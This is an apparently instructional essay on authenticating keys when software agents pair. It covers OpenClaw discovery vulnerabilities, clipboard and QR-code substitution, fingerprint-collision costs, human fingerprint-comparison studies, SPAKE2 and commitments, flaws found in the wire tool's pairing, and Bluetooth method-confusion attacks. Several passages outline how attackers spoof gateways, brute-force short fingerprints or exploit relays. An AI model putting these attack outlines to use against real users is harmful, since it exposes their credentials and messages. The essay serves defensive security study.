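NVD's *CVE-2026-26327 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes two ways in which app versions before 2026.2.14 wrongly trusted connection details announced on the network. The iOS and macOS apps built the gateway's address from the announced names and port. The iOS and Android apps let the announced fingerprint override one they had already stored. On a shared network, Mallory could announce a false gateway, and an app might connect to it, accept its certificate, or both. The app could then send her the real gateway's token or password.

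The second error was worse than trust on first use because these apps replaced the stored pin when an unsigned broadcast offered a different one. An attacker who had missed the first connection could try again at any later time. An SSH client with the same flaw would replace the server's saved key in `known_hosts` with the key of whichever machine answered.

The flaw put few people at risk because the iOS and Android apps were early test versions that neither app store offered to the public. It mainly affected developers and testers, along with users of any other released program that relied on discovery over a shared network. GitHub still rated the severity as high, at 7.1 out of 10. GitHub's *OpenClaw allows unauthenticated discovery TXT records to steer routing and TLS pinning* (2026) explains that this score measures the bug's technical severity, while the apps' limited distribution mainly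 affects the risk in a particular environment.

Version 2026.2.14 made these changes:

- Apps prefer the address that they get by looking up the announced service, rather than the names and port in the text fields.
- An announced fingerprint can no longer override a stored pin.
- The iOS and Android apps show the fingerprint and ask the user to confirm it before they store a first pin, and they connect directly to a discovered gateway only over an encrypted connection.
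- The Android app no longer turns off the check of a certificate's host name everywhere, but skips it only when it uses a pin.

The change to stored pins fixes the most serious part of the problem. The change to addresses does less, because on a local network whichever machine made the announcement also answers the lookup. OpenClaw's *Bonjour discovery* now describes a stricter rule for the macOS app, under which the looked-up address is also treated as a hint. If the user selects a nearby gateway, the app only opens a form for editing the connection. The user must then supply a trusted address or a setup code from the gateway's owner, and the app imports no pin from the announcement.

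Before pinning a fingerprint for the first time, the phone apps now ask the user to confirm it, as SSH does by default. OpenClaw intends the user to check the fingerprint against a separate source, but a user who taps "trust" without checking is still relying on trust on first use.

Within weeks, the same fault also turned up in OpenClaw's remote onboarding, the command-line procedure for connecting to a gateway on another machine (CVE-2026-41342). According to GitHub's *OpenClaw* (2026), the procedure saved a discovered gateway's address and connection details without first asking the user whether to trust it. A false announcement during setup could therefore direct the user to Mallory's gateway, which would collect credentials and traffic from then on. Versions up to 2026.3.24 had the flaw. Since version 2026.3.28, the program asks for confirmation before it saves anything.

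This flaw probably exposed more people than the one in the phone apps, because it was in the main OpenClaw package rather than a test version. Mallory still had to be on the same network, or have another way to falsify discovery, when the user ran the setup.

Two related flaws came to light around the same time. In CVE-2026-35659, which GitHub's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes in an advisory from 26 March, the command-line program used the announced name and port when it failed to look up the service. It now returns no address in that case. The other flaw, listed in GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026), affected discovery across Tailscale, which joins machines in different places into one private network. The macOS app accepted any machine on that network as its source of DNS answers and could be made to send out the operator's credentials.

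### Replaced strings and QR codes in practice

Criminals already replace strings between copying and pasting. Microsoft's *Crypto clipper uses Tor worm like propagation for persistence control* (2026) describes Windows malware, active since February 2026, that spreads through disguised shortcut files on USB sticks. The malware checks the clipboard about every half second and, when it finds a cryptocurrency address, replaces it with one that belongs to the attackers, so a victim who pastes it sends them the money.

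Cryptocurrency addresses are closely parallel to fingerprints, because many of them are hashes of public keys. The malware that replaces these addresses substitutes lookalikes, much like the fuzzy fingerprints that Gutmann planned to test. It replaces an older-format Bitcoin address, which starts with "1", with one that has the same first two characters. Attackers need to prepare at most 58 addresses to match every possible second character, because Bitcoin writes these addresses with an alphabet of 58 characters.

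Microsoft found that the malware looked for cryptocurrency addresses, private keys and the word lists that restore wallets, but not for agents' connection strings. Adding those would be easy, because a program can recognise `oc-pair://` as readily as the start of a Bitcoin address. The substituted string wouldn't need to resemble the original, since people rarely remember how a setup code begins.

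If Bob's agent runs on the infected laptop, substituting the string adds little to Mallory's powers. The malware can also execute any code its operators send, so they can take over the agent without touching the string. The substitution matters more when Bob copies the string on that laptop and uses it to set up a clean machine, such as a server, because the altered string then gives the operators control of a computer their malware never infected.

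Attackers have used false pairing codes against users of the messaging app Signal. To link a second device to an account, the user normally scans a QR code that holds an identifier and the new device's public key. *Signals of Trouble* (Black, 2025) describes how a suspected Russian espionage group copied Signal's web pages for group invitations and changed the script behind the button. Instead of opening a link to join the group, the script opened a device-linking address with a public key that the attackers controlled. Victims thought they were joining a group, but they linked the attackers' device to their account. The attackers then received every new message at the same time as the victims.

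Other attackers presented linking codes as security alerts, as Signal's own pairing instructions, or as part of an app that the Ukrainian military uses to guide artillery. In most of these cases, the attackers sent the victim a false code from the start rather than intercepting a genuine one from a friend. The cases are therefore better evidence that people can't tell whose key a code contains than that chat services alter messages in transit.

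FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) reports that Russian intelligence services used phishing to gain access to thousands of messaging accounts. That figure covers the whole campaign, including attacks that did not use linking codes. The targets included officials, military personnel and journalists. In June, FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) described the campaign as ongoing.

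Black advises Signal users to check their list of linked devices regularly, since an attacker's device appears there as an extra entry. A similar list of his agent's peers would not reveal the attack to Bob, because it would contain the one entry he expects for Alice, with Mallory's key stored in it.

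## Checking a fingerprint over a second channel

Alice and Bob can detect Mallory's key by comparing fingerprints over a channel other than the one that carried the connection string. Engineers call this an out-of-band check. If Mallory has put herself between the two agents, Bob's agent holds her key under Alice's name. Its fingerprint differs from that of Alice's real key, and a phone call may be enough to reveal the difference.

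### Comparing the keys that the agents hold

The check has five steps:

1. Alice's agent computes a fingerprint from its own public key and shows it to her.
2. Bob's agent connects, receives a public key, computes that key's fingerprint and waits.
3. Alice reads her fingerprint to Bob over the second channel.
4. Bob compares all of it with the fingerprint that his agent shows.
5. If every character matches, Bob confirms. His agent pins the key and only then sends the handoff token.

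Both fingerprints have to come from the keys, not from a copy of the connection string. If Alice reads hers from the chat window, a hostile chat service could show her the altered message, and her fingerprint would match Bob's. If Bob reads his from the chat window and malware changed the string on his clipboard, he will see the genuine fingerprint even though his agent holds Mallory's key.

If Bob's agent sent the token before he confirmed, Mallory could use it to enrol with Alice before he noticed the attack.

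Alice needs to check Bob's key too, because anyone who read the string could have used the token before he did. Her agent doesn't receive his key until he enrols, so it should give the new peer no permissions until she has compared the enrolled key's fingerprint with the one Bob reads to her.

A single fingerprint can cover both keys. In *Peer-to-Peer Presence Verification for Relationship-Bound Authorization* (Rodriguez, 2026), an experimental draft for an internet protocol, each device sorts the two public keys into a fixed order, puts a fixed piece of text in front and hashes the result with SHA-256. Both devices get the same fingerprint if each holds the other's genuine key. Signal and WhatsApp instead show 60 digits, 30 for each person's key.

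A mismatch can have a harmless cause. The two programs may use different hash functions or notations, or one may show the fingerprint of a certificate and the other that of the key inside it. Bob shouldn't confirm the key until he and Alice have found such a cause. Sending a new string through the same chat wouldn't rule out an attack, because Mallory could alter that too.

A fingerprint sent in the same message as the key adds no security, because Mallory can replace both. Sending it in a separate message through the same chat doesn't help either.

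### What makes a channel independent

The second channel has to deliver the fingerprint unchanged, but it doesn't have to be secret, since Mallory gains nothing by overhearing a fingerprint. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (2023) assumes an attacker who can replace keys in transit but can't modify messages on the channel where people compare fingerprints. This assumption is reasonable for Alice and Bob if Mallory would have to control both channels at once. They can check this by asking whether a single break-in would give her both.

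Chat and email often aren't separate enough for a fingerprint check. If Alice uses one account for both, anyone with her password controls both. Separate accounts are better, but if she can reset her chat password by email, someone who breaks into her email can also get into her chat. And if Bob reads both on one infected laptop, malware can change what he sees in each. For its own pairing codes, slancha-wire's *Agent integration* suggests comparing over a voice call or a separate text channel. A text channel is separate enough only if no single account or device gives access to both channels.

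Alice can also publish the fingerprint on her website. Mallory then has to alter the page as well as the chat, and Alice may notice the change. Bob must already know the page's address, because Mallory could replace a link in the chat with one to her own page. If the website runs on the same machine as Alice's agent, someone who breaks into that machine can replace both the key and the page.

A phone call is harder to alter, because Mallory would have to change the characters as Alice reads them aloud. Bob should call a number he had before the string arrived, because a number in the chat message may be Mallory's, and a call through the chat app goes to whoever controls Alice's account.

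Meeting in person is safest, because the fingerprint doesn't pass through any account or network. Rodriguez's protocol accepts only keys exchanged in such meetings, not keys sent by email, messaging app or relay. If both people can see their devices exchange the keys directly, they may skip the fingerprint check. Rodriguez still recommends the check if one device photographs a code on the other's screen, or if the keys travel wirelessly and the people can't see which device sent them. Even a meeting doesn't help if one of the programs is compromised, since it can display any fingerprint.

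### Cloned voices

A phone check used to be secure largely because Bob knew Alice's voice. Software can now imitate a particular person, and Rodriguez considers audio and video unreliable for sensitive approvals unless something else authenticates them.

A cloned voice helps Mallory more when she places the call than when Bob does. If she calls Bob in Alice's voice, she can read out the fingerprint of her own key, which will match what his agent shows even if he compares every character. If Bob calls a number he has had for Alice for years, Mallory also has to receive the call, for example by persuading the phone company to move Alice's number to another SIM card.

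Calling back is therefore a better defence than listening for something odd in the voice. Bob can also ask about something that only Alice would know, as long as the answer isn't in the chat history, which Mallory may have read.

### How many characters are enough

Mallory can pass the check without Alice's key if she finds a key of her own whose fingerprint looks the same. Each key she generates has a 1 in 2^k chance of matching k displayed bits, so she needs about 2^k attempts on average.

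*Blockchain Address Poisoning* (Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast such a search runs for Ethereum addresses, which are shortened hashes of public keys. On one Nvidia RTX 8000 graphics card, a freely available program generated about 516 million addresses per second. Speeds will differ for other kinds of key, but the table shows the rough scale.

| Bits displayed | Hexadecimal characters | Average attempts | Time on one graphics card |
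|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 4.3 billion | 8 seconds |
| 64 | 16 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1,130 years |
| 128 | 32 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2 × 10^22 years |

The agent tool `wire` displays an agent's fingerprint as eight hexadecimal characters, such as `f8bcf90c`. Mallory could find a key with the same fingerprint in seconds with a graphics card, or in about 15 hours on the MacBook Air that Tsuchiya and colleagues also tested. The short fingerprint is useful for telling agents apart but can't authenticate a key. For pairing, `wire` uses six-digit codes, which work on a different principle.

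A 64-bit fingerprint is safe from someone with one graphics card, but an attacker can easily divide the search among many. A thousand cards would finish in just over a year. The search would cost roughly $26 million at the rental price Tsuchiya and colleagues assume, about $63 per card per day, and a government could afford that. A 128-bit search would be impractical with this method on any budget.

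The search takes fewer attempts if the attacker is willing to impersonate any of several agents. With r possible targets, the average number of attempts falls to 2^k divided by r. If a million agents use 64-bit fingerprints, one card would find a match for one of them in about ten hours.

Designers can slow an attacker's search by making each fingerprint harder to compute. Signal and WhatsApp repeat the hash 5,200 times, which multiplies the attacker's work by up to 5,200. This adds useful protection to a long fingerprint but doesn't make a short one safe, because a 32-bit search would still take only about 12 hours.

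A combined fingerprint of both people's keys is also weaker because a man-in-the-middle can choose two false keys, one for Alice and one for Bob. If Mallory knows both genuine keys in advance, perhaps from published agent cards, she needs only one pair of false keys that makes both screens show the same value. For a 60-bit fingerprint, about 2^30 keys for each side will probably contain such a pair, and one graphics card can generate them in about four seconds. Rodriguez regards 60 displayed bits as practically infeasible to match, and finding a single key that fits would indeed take the same card about 70 years. Rodriguez's in-person exchange also gives Mallory little chance to search for a pair. Anyone who uses a combined fingerprint for keys sent over a chat should display twice as many bits. The numbers in Signal and WhatsApp avoid the problem because each half depends on only one person's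 key.

These figures assume that Bob compares everything on the screen. If he looks only at the first four and last four characters of a 64-character fingerprint, Mallory has to match only 32 of its 256 bits. If he looks at only three characters at each end, she needs about 17 million attempts, which take a thirtieth of a second.

### How well people compare

For *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations* (2016), Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues recruited 1,047 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants decided whether a fingerprint on a picture of a business card matched one on a picture of a phone. Each participant made 40 comparisons that counted, four of which were simulated attacks. The formats included hexadecimal characters, digits and computer-generated sentences such as "That lazy snow agrees upon our tall offer."

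In each attack, the false fingerprint shared 80 of its 112 bits with the real one, including the first 24 and the last 24. An attacker can make such a lookalike with far fewer than 2^80 attempts, because a random key matches about half of the 64 middle bits by chance. The attacker mainly has to match the 48 bits at the ends. Dechand and colleagues calculate that 2^49 attempts give about a two-in-three chance of finding a lookalike.

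In *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?*, Tan, Bauer and colleagues (2017) had 661 participants compare fingerprints as part of another task. Each participant played an accountant who had to update the social security numbers of 30 employees and check a fingerprint for each. One of the 30 fingerprints was false, as a simulated attack. Between 6 and 72 per cent of these attacks succeeded, depending on the format and settings.

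Cranor (2017), a co-author of the study, adds in the talk *Real humans, simulated attacks* that the five text formats had similar error rates. The three picture formats were faster to compare, but their error rates varied more, and participants missed the most attacks with pictures of unicorns. Participants also made more mistakes picking the matching fingerprint from a list than judging a single pair.

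*The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* tested fingerprints of 20, 40 and 60 digits in the style of Signal and WhatsApp. Each of the 162 participants included in the analysis saw one length and compared 20 pairs. Twelve pairs were identical, four were completely different, and four were lookalikes that differed only in one group of five digits just past the middle. The table shows how often people accepted the lookalikes in the three experiments.

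| Experiment | Format | Lookalikes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Dechand and colleagues | 28 hexadecimal characters | 10.4% |
| | 34 digits | 6.3% |
| | Generated sentences | 3.0% |
| Tan and colleagues | 48 digits | 35% |
| *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* | 20 digits | 13.2% |
| | 40 digits | 30.9% |
| | 60 digits | 43.5% |

The rates aren't directly comparable. Dechand and colleagues' lookalikes were easier to spot, differing in about 8 of 28 hexadecimal characters, compared with at most 5 of 60 digits in the length experiment. Their participants also knew they were looking for eavesdroppers and saw an attack in one of every ten comparisons. In a pilot study, people who saw attacks more often caught more of them. Real attacks are much rarer, so Tan and colleagues' design, with one attack among 30 routine checks, is probably closer to everyday use.

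The 43.5 per cent figure for Signal and WhatsApp comes from an attack that needs far more computing power than anyone has. Mallory would have to match 25 of the 30 digits that depend on the false key, which would take one graphics card about 600 million years even without the repeated hashing. The equivalent lookalike for a 20-digit fingerprint would take only about 100,000 attempts. Shorter fingerprints are therefore not safer, even though people compare them more accurately.

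In a thesis, Livsey found that comparing fingerprints by eye was more efficient than reading them aloud, but saw no difference in how well participants spotted attacks.

Participants in all these experiments were told to compare fingerprints, but users of messaging apps first have to discover that the check exists. *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Fingerprints* (2021) describes an earlier experiment with Signal in which 21 of 28 computer science students failed to verify the other person's key. In studies of WhatsApp, Viber and Telegram, participants didn't know that they needed to verify a key and couldn't do it without extra instruction. Better wording and redesigned screens helped in later studies, so some of these failures were caused by the apps' design rather than by limits of human attention.

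### What partial comparison costs

Cryptocurrency users face a similar task whenever they pay someone. An Ethereum address has 40 hexadecimal digits, and wallet programs often show only the first and last few. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) notes that users then often identify an address by those digits alone. In a scam called address poisoning, an attacker watches the public record of payments and generates an address that resembles one the victim has paid. The attacker then makes a tiny or worthless transfer so that the lookalike appears in the victim's payment history, and the victim may later copy it by mistake.

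Tsuchiya and colleagues counted 270 million address poisoning attempts against 17 million victims on two blockchains between July 2022 and June 2024. The attackers received 6,633 payments, worth at least $83.8 million. Dau, Nguyen and colleagues (*The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum*, 2026) found 4,209 payments worth about $166 million between November 2022 and May 2025. The periods overlap, so the two counts probably share many payments.

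One payment accounts for about $70 million of the total that Dau and colleagues report. The victim had just sent a small sum to the right address, possibly as a test. A lookalike address appeared in the payment history within minutes, and about an hour later the victim sent the large sum to it. The two addresses had the same first four and last six digits. At the speed that Tsuchiya and colleagues measured, one graphics card could find such a match in about 35 minutes. Bitcoinist's *Crypto Alert* (2026) reports two more large losses, of $50 million in December 2025 and $12.2 million in January 2026.

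Only about one attempt in 40,000 led to a payment, but this rate is a poor measure of how carefully people compare addresses, because many victims may never have copied one from their history. Attackers can still profit at a low success rate. Most of the largest groups matched no more than 14 digits, which Tsuchiya and colleagues estimate would cost about $43 in computing for a group with a million addresses to imitate. One group matched up to 20 digits at a cost of at most $1.7 million and still made a profit.

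These users' mistakes show that people will trust the ends of a long string even with millions of dollars at stake, and that criminals can easily produce strings to exploit this. They don't measure how often a deliberate check fails, because nobody had asked these users to verify a fingerprint.

### Why the check is still worth making

A few people who check fingerprints can protect many who don't, because an attacker who replaces keys on many connections can't know in advance who will compare fingerprints. If 1 per cent of people make a proper check and Mallory attacks 500 connections, the probability that at least one person notices is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99 per cent. Someone would probably soon detect a relay operator who replaced everybody's keys.

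This works only if the person who finds a mismatch reports it. Gutmann's inquiry among SSH support staff suggests that many people would just try again. Other people's checks also don't help if Mallory targets only Alice and Bob. On the same assumption, she would have a 99 per cent chance of going unnoticed, so Alice and Bob have to compare fingerprints themselves.

When Alice and Bob meet, Alice's device can show its fingerprint as a QR code, and Bob's device can scan it and compare all 256 bits. Shahandashti, in a presentation of the experiment on fingerprint length, recommends automatic comparison wherever possible because it accepts only complete matches. Scanning 256 bits takes no longer than scanning 32, so shortening the fingerprint saves no time. Bob has to scan the code from Alice's own screen, because if she sends it as a picture through the chat, Mallory can replace it along with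 the string.

When they can't meet, Alice can send the full fingerprint as text over the second channel. Bob pastes it into his program, as OpenSSH allows at its prompt for a new key, and the program compares every character. He must copy it from the second channel, because a fingerprint copied from the original string would match whatever key Mallory had put there. If the program requires a pasted or scanned fingerprint, Bob can't approve the key with a careless tap, as he could at the confirmation prompt in OpenClaw's phone apps.

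## Short pairing codes and spoken digits

A fingerprint has to be long because Mallory can search for a lookalike key on her own machines for as long as she likes. Alice and Bob need only eight characters or six digits if their agents follow a protocol that limits her to one live attempt while they are connecting. They can agree on a short secret code beforehand and enter it on both sides, or they can compare a few digits that both agents compute after exchanging keys.

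### How SPAKE2 turns a short code into a strong key

Suppose Alice's agent generates the code `73-2QXC4P` and Alice reads it to Bob over the phone. It would be unsafe for the agents to hash the code and use the result as an encryption key, because only about 107 billion codes have this form and an eavesdropper who recorded a single message could try them all. One graphics card would need three and a half minutes to do this at the speed that Tsuchiya and colleagues measured for Ethereum addresses.

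A password-authenticated key exchange (PAKE) prevents this search. In *SoK*, a survey of thirty years of such protocols, Hao and van Oorschot say that a good PAKE stops an attacker from testing guesses offline and allows only one guess per run. It also keeps past sessions safe if the password leaks later.

SPAKE2 is a PAKE that needs one message from each side. It works with points on an elliptic curve, including two fixed points, G and S, that everyone knows. A computer can easily add points and multiply a point by a whole number, but it can't feasibly reverse the multiplication, so someone who knows G and aG can't work out the number a.

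1. Both agents turn the code into the same number, w.
2. Alice's agent picks a random number a and sends aG + wS. Bob's agent picks b and sends bG + wS.
3. Alice's agent subtracts wS from Bob's message, which leaves bG, and multiplies this by a. Bob's agent does the same with Alice's message and b. Both now have abG.
4. Each agent hashes abG together with the code and the two messages to get a 256-bit key.

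An eavesdropper learns nothing about the code from the messages, because for every possible w there is some a that would have produced the same message.

Mallory can also take part by guessing a code, turning it into w′, and sending mG + w′S to Alice's agent in Bob's place. If the guess is right, she and Alice's agent both compute amG. If it is wrong, Alice's agent gets an extra term, a(w′ − w)S, in its result. To check any other code against that result, Mallory would need aS, which she can't compute. She therefore learns only that her guess was wrong, and Alice's agent notices the failure because the next encrypted message doesn't decrypt. RustCrypto's *Crate spake2*, the documentation for a SPAKE2 library, likewise states that an active attacker gets exactly one guess. With a code like Alice's, that guess has a 1 in 107 billion chance of being right.

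The protection depends on how the designers chose S. If Mallory knew a number s such that S = sG, she could compute aS for each candidate code and test all the codes after a single exchange. Hao and van Oorschot therefore classify SPAKE2 as a protocol that relies on a trusted setup, which requires that nobody know how the fixed points are related.

PAKEs are easy to get wrong. The first, which Bellovin and Merritt published in 1992, encrypted a public key with the password. An eavesdropper who decrypted it with a wrong password sometimes got a number too large to be a valid key, and could then rule out that password. The standards body IEEE worked on a PAKE standard from 2000 to 2008, and Hao and van Oorschot report that nearly all the protocols it selected had security problems. Wi-Fi, Apple's iCloud and electronic passports now use PAKEs.

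### From invitation codes to Magic Wormhole

Pairing codes for agents descend from a scheme that Warner (2012) proposed in *Invitation protocol*, a message to the developers of the file storage system Tahoe-LAFS. Alice sends her public key to a relay and gives Bob a 16-byte invitation code by some other route. Warner assumed that an attacker runs the relay but learns the code only after the exchange ends.

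Another member of the mailing list, Michael Rogers, had asked why Mallory couldn't read the code on its way to Bob. Warner replied that she would have to watch every channel Alice and Bob might use and then act within moments. Someone who searched public chats for any invitation could use Bob's code before he did. But Bob would then get an error and complain to Alice, who would delete the entry and try again.

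This defence is weaker when a chat service or a compromised bot carries the code, because either one can read every message and react immediately.

Warner later wrote Magic Wormhole, a program for sending files. The sender's program prints a code, such as `7-crossover-clockwork` in the magic-wormhole documentation, and the receiver types it in. The number identifies the mailbox on the server, and the two words are the secret for SPAKE2. Each word comes from a list of 256, so there are 65,536 combinations, far fewer than a 16-byte code has. But an attacker gets only one guess before the exchange fails and the sender needs a new code.

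### Digits that don't have to be secret

If Mallory learns the code before Bob enters it, SPAKE2 doesn't help. She can pair with Alice in his place, or run one exchange with each of them and become a man in the middle.

A short authentication string can safely be overheard, as a fingerprint can. The agents exchange public keys openly and compute a few digits from the exchange, and Alice reads hers to Bob. *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels Based on Short Authenticated Strings* (Vaudenay, 2005) contrasts this with a PAKE, which needs a channel that keeps the short secret both confidential and unaltered. A short authentication string only has to arrive unaltered from the right person, so a phone call, a voicemail message or even a postcard will do.

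Simply hashing both public keys and keeping six digits of the result is insecure, because Mallory can choose her keys last. She gives Bob a false key, which determines the digits on his screen. She then generates other keys until one, hashed with Alice's, produces the same six digits. This takes about a million attempts on average, or two thousandths of a second at the speed of the graphics card above. The digits Alice and Bob read out then match, so they confirm the connection.

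### Why the digits need a commitment

Vaudenay's remedy is a commitment, a value that fixes a choice without revealing it. An agent can make one by hashing its choice together with a long random number. It opens the commitment later by disclosing both, and the other side checks the hash. To authenticate Alice's key to Bob, the agents proceed as follows, with six decimal digits here in place of Vaudenay's string of bits:

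1. Alice's agent picks a random six-digit number. It sends her public key and a commitment that covers both the key and the number.
2. Bob's agent replies with a random six-digit number of its own.
3. Alice's agent opens the commitment.
4. Each agent adds the two numbers and keeps the last six digits. Alice reads out her result, and Bob checks it against his.

Mallory has to go through these steps twice, posing as Bob to Alice and as Alice to Bob. With Bob, she must commit to a false key and a number before she sees his number. With Alice, she must send a number before Alice's agent reveals its own. She has therefore fixed all her choices before she learns the second genuine number, so the results match with a probability of only 1 in a million, and searching through keys no longer improves her odds. Vaudenay proves that no practical attacker can do noticeably better in a single attempt,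 provided the commitment scheme is secure. The agents can run the protocol in both directions at once to authenticate Bob's key too.

Mallory's chances improve with more attempts. If she can start a thousand runs with Alice and a thousand with Bob, and hold back Alice's spoken or recorded strings until one matches, she has a million pairs to choose from. For two people who stop after three tries, Vaudenay calculates that 15 bits, or five digits, give about the same security as a bank card's PIN. For a network of a million participants who each run the protocol a thousand times, he recommends 50 bits, which keeps the risk that a given user accepts a forgery below about one in a thousand.

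A six-digit code holds about 20 bits. That is enough for two people if a mismatch ends the pairing and they have to start again by hand, but not for agents that keep retrying on their own.

### The code and the digits in `wire`

Until June 2026, the agent messaging tool `wire` (package name slancha-wire) combined a short pairing code with spoken digits. Its source file *sas.rs* describes the procedure. Alice's program printed a code of two decimal digits and six characters from a 32-character alphabet, which gives 100 × 32^6, or about 2^36.6, possibilities. Bob entered the code, and the two programs ran SPAKE2 through a relay. Each program then displayed six digits, such as `384-217`, for Alice and Bob to compare aloud. Once both had confirmed the match, the programs exchanged their agent cards and mailbox details, encrypted under a key derived from the SPAKE2 result.

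If the code stays secret, the digits add little, because an attacker without the code ends up with different keys from Alice and Bob and can't decrypt the agent cards. The digits matter when the code leaks, and slancha-wire rated its protection in that case as "strong". It told users they could send the code by text message or another channel they didn't fully trust, as long as they compared the digits in a call or in person. The rating credited the digits with about 36 bits, which is the strength of the code, and relied on the digits being tied to the shared key and both public keys.

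The rating also required the exchange to include a commitment, and `wire` had none. In wire's *pair_session.rs*, which ran the live pairing, each program sent its SPAKE2 message to the relay immediately, then waited for the other's. If Mallory ran the relay and knew the code, she could hold both messages and choose her replies after seeing them. As with a combined fingerprint, she could prepare candidate replies for both sides, and about a thousand for each would give her a better than even chance of making the digits match. An ordinary computer can do this in about a second. Alice and Bob would then confirm the matching digits and accept Mallory's keys.

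The live code also hashed different inputs from those in the design. The function that computed the digits took the shared key and both public keys, but the pairing code passed it two halves of the shared key in place of the public keys. This probably did little harm by itself, because a genuine shared key would have protected the agent cards that followed. Using the public keys would not have removed the need for a commitment, since Mallory could have tried different public keys in her search.

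A more serious problem was that `wire` let the relay find the code. Each program sent the relay a SHA-256 hash of the whole code so that the relay could match the two sides. A hostile relay could hash all 107 billion possible codes until it found a match. This took minutes on a single graphics card, and a pairing session stayed open for ten minutes. The relay could also prepare a table of hashes in advance, because the hash included nothing that changed between pairings. The lookup hash therefore let the relay test guesses, which SPAKE2 alone would have prevented. The relay operator, who is explicitly untrusted in the design, could carry out the whole attack without anyone leaking the code.

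Both faults are simple to fix. Magic Wormhole finds the mailbox by a number that isn't part of the secret. Each program could also first send only a hash of its SPAKE2 message, then reveal the message once it had the other side's hash. Mallory would then have to commit to her replies before she could compute the digits, and her chance of success would fall to 1 in a million.

In May 2026 slancha-wire offered the code and digits as an option for people who didn't trust the channel that carried its usual one-paste invitation. Version 0.15.0, released on 7 June, dropped the method, and Slancha's *wire* lists it among the older features removed. A user now dials a name, the program fetches the matching agent card, and the other operator accepts the request. The card is signed with its own key, so the signature can't show whose key it is. If the user can't trust the directory that supplied the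 card, Slancha recommends checking the fingerprint over another channel or using a one-time invitation, because a user who does neither is trusting the key on first use.

### Whether to prefer codes or digits

Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force argued about the two methods in July 2025, while deciding whether to add a PAKE to TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Jackson (2025), in *Device Pairing*, answered Richard Barnes, who considered short authentication strings worse for both users and security. Barnes pointed out that both devices must be able to show a changing value and that users have to compare the results. If users skip the comparison or get it wrong, the devices still connect, whereas a mistake with a PAKE prevents the connection.

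Jackson supported work on the PAKE extension but doubted that it offered much for pairing devices. If one device has a screen and the other a keyboard, the first can show the authentication string and the user can type it into the second, which rejects a wrong entry. The user then does exactly what a PAKE would require. By Jackson's account, the choice depends on the devices:

| What the devices have | Code with a PAKE | Short authentication string |
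|---|---|---|
| One has a display, the other an input | Works | Works |
| Both have only displays | Doesn't work | Works |
| Both have only inputs | Works | Doesn't work |
| One has neither | Works with a short built-in secret | Doesn't work; the device needs a long built-in secret |

Barnes's worry that people will skip comparisons is consistent with the results of the fingerprint experiments, but typing the digits largely removes that risk. Alice still has to hear from Bob that his agent accepted the digits before she confirms on her side.

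The two methods differ in security, although Jackson calls it identical. If Mallory overhears a PAKE code before Bob enters it, she can use it herself, whereas overhearing an authentication string gains her nothing. Since Alice's and Bob's machines usually have both screens and keyboards, this difference matters more to them than the table does. In a chat that others can read but not alter, digits with a commitment are safe, but a code isn't. If Mallory can alter the chat, neither method is safe. A code's advantage is that Alice can hand it over before either agent is online, for example when she sees Bob at work.

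### When two devices use different methods

Bluetooth supports both secret codes and codes that users compare. In Passkey Entry, one device displays six random digits, which the user types into the other, and the digits must stay secret during pairing. In Numeric Comparison, one device commits to its random number before receiving the other's. Both devices then compute six digits from their keys and random numbers, and the user confirms that the digits match, which works even if others can see them. The devices choose a method based on the screens and buttons each reports having, and these reports aren't authenticated.

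von Tschirschnitz, Peuckert and colleagues (2021), in *Method Confusion Attack on Bluetooth Pairing*, showed that an attacker can make the two devices use different methods. Suppose a user wants to pair a phone with a watch:

1. Mallory jams the watch's announcements and advertises her own device under the same name, so the phone connects to her.
2. She tells the phone that she has only a display. The phone therefore chooses Passkey Entry and asks the user for six digits.
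3. She also connects to the watch and starts Numeric Comparison. The watch displays six digits, which Mallory's device has computed too.
4. She uses those digits as the passkey with the phone. The user copies them from the watch to the phone and presses "confirm" on the watch.

Both devices accept Mallory, although she hasn't broken the cryptography of either method. She succeeds because the phone treats the digits as a secret while the watch treats them as public.

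The attack worked in every case the researchers tried, with an Android phone, an iPhone and a Windows laptop on one side and a Samsung watch and a device for authorising bank transfers on the other. They also asked 40 people at a university event to pair the banking device with a phone during the attack. Nobody noticed it, and 37 completed the pairing. The participants were fairly experienced with technology, but they had few clues to the attack. In a survey of more than 35 popular devices, the researchers found none whose screen for displaying a passkey differed clearly from its screen for comparing digits.

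Shi and colleagues proposed a repair that adds a second set of six digits, computed from the first set and from the messages that determined the pairing method. *Rediscovering Method Confusion in Proposed Security Fixes for Bluetooth* (von Tschirschnitz, Peuckert and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways around it. In the first attack, one device runs the repaired Numeric Comparison while the attacker takes the other through two ordinary Passkey Entry pairings in a row. The user copies both sets of digits, and the attacker ends up between the devices. In the second, both devices use repaired methods, but different ones. One device detects the problem, but the other still pairs with the attacker. The researchers implemented the repair, which nobody had done before, and carried out both attacks on a pair of Raspberry Pi computers.

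von Tschirschnitz and colleagues propose two new methods that devices can safely offer side by side. In the replacement for Passkey Entry, the displayed digits depend on both public keys and on random numbers, one of them fixed by a commitment. The user types the digits into the other device, and both devices use them as the password for a PAKE. The receiving device then checks that the digits also match the keys. An attacker thus has to defeat a PAKE and a short authentication string at once. The paper includes a security proof, and the researchers have run the design on ordinary Bluetooth hardware.

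Agent software can avoid the original confusion by making secret codes look different from public digits. In `wire`, the code contained a hyphen and normally letters, and the program rejected any other format, so nobody could have entered the six comparison digits as a code. A tool that used six digits for both and let the other side pick the method would have the same flaw as Bluetooth.

A distinct format doesn't help if malware controls what a screen shows or what a device receives as input. In *The Bluetooth CYBORG* (2021), Troncoso and Hale studied Passkey Entry under that assumption, which earlier analyses had mostly left out. They cite an attack called Tap 'n Ghost, which makes a phone display a pairing request and then fakes the touch that accepts it, even if the user tries to refuse. They found that every existing version of Passkey Entry fails in their model. Changes to the protocol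 made it secure against some of these attackers, but the strongest version requires a display and an input on both devices.

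## What a signature on an invitation proves

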